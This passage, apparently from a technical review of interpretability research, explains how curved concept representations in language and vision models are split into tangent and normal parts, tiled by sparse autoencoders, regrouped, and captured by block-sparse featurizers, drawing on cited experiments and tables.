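h = (cos θ, sin θ, 2),

with a circular concept in the first two coordinates and an ordinary feature of strength 2 in the third. One can move around the circle or up and down the third axis. Projecting h onto these tangent directions gives (0, 0, 2), which is the ordinary feature. The remainder, called the normal part, is (cos θ, sin θ, 0), which is the circle. The split requires only the tangent space, and no knowledge of which concepts the activation contains.

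To test this, Mackey and colleagues trained a small network with 16-dimensional activations to do two tasks together: add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours, and reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers. The network represented addition on two circles, which occupy four dimensions, and the list along straight directions in eight other dimensions. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reconstruction almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition but badly damaged the reconstruction.

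Mackey and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were close to ideal. The circles were nearly perfect, and 12 of the 16 dimensions were enough to keep everything perpendicular. Language models, by contrast, have to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions.

They then applied the split to Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and Llama-3.2 3B. They read each part with the J-lens, a recent Anthropic tool that estimates which output tokens an intermediate activation will eventually make more likely. The score is the rank of the expected token, so lower is better.

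In Qwen, the tangent part alone gave better ranks than the whole activation on five of six sets of tests and matched it on the sixth, poetry. In OLMo and Llama, it did better on translation-like multilingual tests, typos and word associations, and equally well on poetry. The normal part did worse on all four. Results for questions that chain two facts varied between the models.

Arithmetic was the exception. On tests of intermediate results, the normal part did better than the whole activation in OLMo. Both parts did worse than the whole activation in Llama, which suggests that the task requires both parts in that model. Qwen's arithmetic results improved with the tangent part. This fits Hindupur and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model of the same size compares numbers mostly along single directions, although comparing numbers is a different task.

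The results support a narrower kind of linearity than "one direction per concept". The split tests whether a representation can be scaled, and some curved representations can be. If the weekday circle grows with intensity, as it does in GPT-2, the weekdays form a cone. At every point on the cone, the direction straight outward from the tip is tangent to the surface, so the whole weekday representation counts as linear even though the days lie on a ring. Good scores for the tangent part therefore don't imply that a one-output probe or a single steering vector would work.

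The lens is also linear, so these tests provide little evidence about content that only a nonlinear readout could recover. The split depends on which point is treated as zero. Mackey and colleagues justify their choice by noting that models rescale activations around zero, and they have done only preliminary tests of other centres and distances.

### How a dictionary of directions tiles a curve

A sparse autoencoder models each concept as one direction that is either absent or present to some degree. It can still reconstruct a curve by using many directions, each covering part of it, as one did with the circle of weekdays in GPT-2.

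If a sparse autoencoder has N dictionary directions spaced evenly around a circle centred at zero, and only one may be active, it approximates each point using the nearest direction. If two may be active, it can rebuild any point exactly, provided N is at least 3. But training often also penalises autoencoders in proportion to the sum of the coefficients, and this sum is largest for points midway between two neighbouring directions.

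| Directions | Variance missed with one active | Sum of coefficients midway, with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.41 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 1.005 |

Adding directions reduces either the error or the penalty, even though the circle spans only two dimensions. The same thing happened when Mackey and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 28 directions on their small network. Twenty-two of the directions tiled the surface formed by the network's two circles, leaving only six for the eight-number list.

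Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the manifold and is active everywhere on it. In shattering, different directions cover different regions and rarely overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant directions are active together, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold.

They also prove when capture is possible. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions and k dictionary directions span that space. An idealised decoder then captures the manifold if the reconstruction error is low and the largest cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions, μ, satisfies

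μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For a circle, k is 2, so every pair of directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, like Haiku's character count, the limit on μ is 0.091. Even 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would include a pair with a similarity of about 0.09, and trained dictionaries contain much closer pairs. A dictionary that fails this sufficient condition could still capture the curve, but the condition gives little reason to expect that in practice. Ordinary autoencoders also can't use negative coefficients, so two perpendicular directions cover only a quarter of a circle around zero.

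To see what happens in training, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 artificial manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes such as circles, spheres and Swiss rolls. They embedded the manifolds in 128 dimensions, made each data point by adding together points from a few of them, and trained autoencoders with 512 directions on the result. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when about four directions were active at a time. They shattered the manifolds when fewer were active and diluted them when more were.

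They found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B too. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19, with 64 to 256 directions active, and kept the autoencoders that explained at least 85% of the variance. For each concept, they counted how many directions a good reconstruction needed. The reconstruction kept improving as they added directions, well beyond the number of dimensions the concept occupies. On the curve of years, some directions responded to a decade and others to the last digit, so they became active every ten years.

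A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "early 1980s" looks like a complete concept but may cover only part of a curve representing years. Two training runs can place their features at different points on the curve and reconstruct it equally well, so differences in features between runs don't necessarily mean that the underlying concept is unstable. Steering with one of these features pushes the activation in a single local direction instead of around the curve.

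### Putting the tiles back together

One can try to group the tiles of a trained autoencoder. Engels and colleagues grouped directions by angle, which works when many neighbouring tiles overlap. But the directions that capture a manifold may be perpendicular, and distant tiles on the same curve can point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped directions by when they are active.

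Simple correlations are misleading here, because some directions are active almost everywhere and concepts often occur together in text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model from physics, which gives each pair of directions a coupling after accounting for all the others. Directions with a positive coupling tend to be active together, as in capture, while those with a strongly negative coupling exclude each other, as neighbouring tiles do in shattering. Either pattern suggests that the two directions belong to the same manifold.

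In a small test on nine directions from three known concepts, these couplings and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the concepts most clearly, while similarity of direction did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround, because directions that belong to several concepts blur the groups.

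### Whether a larger dictionary helps

Training a larger dictionary reduces the variance missed by tiling, but it helps less as the manifold's intrinsic dimension grows. With one direction per patch, halving the width of every patch on a d-dimensional manifold takes 2ᵈ times as many directions and cuts the missed variance to about a quarter. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes about 75% of the missed variance on a curve, but only 16% in eight dimensions and 8% in sixteen.

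Zaher and colleagues measured this on 844 published autoencoders, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They describe the error L of a dictionary with n directions by

L = A n^(−α) + B,

where α is the rate at which a larger dictionary helps and B is the error that remains however large it gets. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, too few to estimate B, so they set it to zero there and fitted the rate alone.

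Their bending measures were the best single predictors of that rate. When they predicted each layer in the 9B model from the others, bending explained 87% of the variation between layers, compared with 74% for intrinsic dimension. Layer depth alone predicted the rate less well. When they left out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, bending and dimension together still explained 83% and 96% of the variation in the two models, more than any formula based on depth.

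Bending and dimension tend to rise together in real layers, so their effects can't be separated there. Zaher and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders, with 32 directions active at a time, on 150 artificial manifolds of 4 to 16 dimensions whose bending and dimension vary independently. The table gives the share of variance that each property explains on its own for manifolds with at least seven dimensions.

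| | Rate of improvement | Error with the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 82% | 23% |
| Bending | 9% | 51% |

So dimension mainly sets the rate and bending mainly sets the remaining error. Bending predicted the rate best in the Gemma result, but setting B to zero can explain this apparent contradiction. Suppose quadrupling the dictionary cuts the reducible error from 0.20 to 0.15. If there is no other error, the fitted rate is 0.21. If bending adds a constant 0.10, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the fitted rate drops to 0.13, even though the reducible error shrinks by the same amount.

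Zaher and colleagues call the remaining error a "geometric wall", but they don't claim it is permanent. In principle, a large enough dictionary can cover any curve with arbitrarily small tiles. They could estimate B at only six Gemma layers, three per model. In both models, ranking the layers by B gave the same order as ranking them by bending and dimension, which would happen by chance about once in 36 times. The published autoencoders of different sizes also had different amounts of training, and the bending measure can respond to noise as well as curvature.

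Someone choosing an autoencoder can usefully compare reconstruction errors at two or three dictionary sizes on the layer of interest. If the error hardly falls as the dictionary grows, an even larger one will mostly add features that each cover a small patch of the manifold.

### Dictionaries made of small subspaces

The alternative is to change the unit of the dictionary. In a block-sparse featurizer, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed for vision models, each unit is a block of several directions. The model rebuilds an activation as

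x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

where D₁ contains the directions of the first block and z₁ is a short list of coordinates within it. Only the k blocks with the longest coordinate lists stay active. Since selection depends only on length, a point can move anywhere around a circle inside a block without switching to another one. The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value it has.

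Blocks also make the description shorter. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 three-direction blocks are active takes about 205 bits, while specifying 60 of 30,000 separate directions takes about 620. The coordinates and the remaining error also take bits. Fel and colleagues included these and found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions of activations in DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Even when a block could use 16 dimensions, it typically used about three.

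On artificial manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance of each concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for the units of an ordinary autoencoder. This scoring favours blocks because it penalises an autoencoder for spreading a concept over several directions, even if those directions together reconstruct it well.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has well-known neurons that detect curved lines at particular orientations. Fel and colleagues found one block that covers all orientations. As the orientation makes one full turn, the block's activation goes around one circle once, a second circle twice and a third three times. These circles account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. Some of the known neurons respond equally to orientations 180 degrees apart because they respond to position on the second circle.

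These shares resemble those of the weekday curve predicted from word counts, and they change the distortion ratio in the same way. With only these three waves, the path between opposite orientations is about 2.9 times as long as the straight line, compared with 1.57 for a plain circle. One couldn't make this measurement from ordinary autoencoder directions, which would show only narrow ranges of orientation.

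An independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) gave less favourable results. It used 64 straight and 64 curved artificial concepts, with the block size and sparsity matched to the data. The table gives the average R² when concepts occur independently and when some tend to occur together.

| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.36 |
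| Grouping afterwards, first method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouping afterwards, second method | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an ordinary autoencoder's directions afterwards closes much of the gap, but it works less well when concepts occur together, as they do in real text. Co-occurrence didn't affect the blocks, but they still split some concepts in two, and changing the number of blocks didn't help. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting by making overlapping blocks compete for each data point, which raised the share of well-recovered concepts from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

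A block is not by itself evidence of a curved concept. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that some blocks had merged up to three unrelated straight features, because every block had three dimensions. Plotting a block's points can reveal this, since three features that rarely occur together form three separate rays instead of a ring or a sheet. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried four ways of mixing block sizes, but none worked. The standard selection rule selected the largest blocks too often, and correcting for size caused the smallest to be selected too often.

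Blocks can also be too small. Three-dimensional blocks suit DINOv3 but would cut up Haiku's character-count curve, which needs six dimensions. For a language-model concept with known values, such as dates or counts, the Manifold Probe is the safer choice because it uses the labels and adds dimensions only while they improve predictions on held-out data. Block-sparse featurizers are more useful for finding curves that nobody has labelled.
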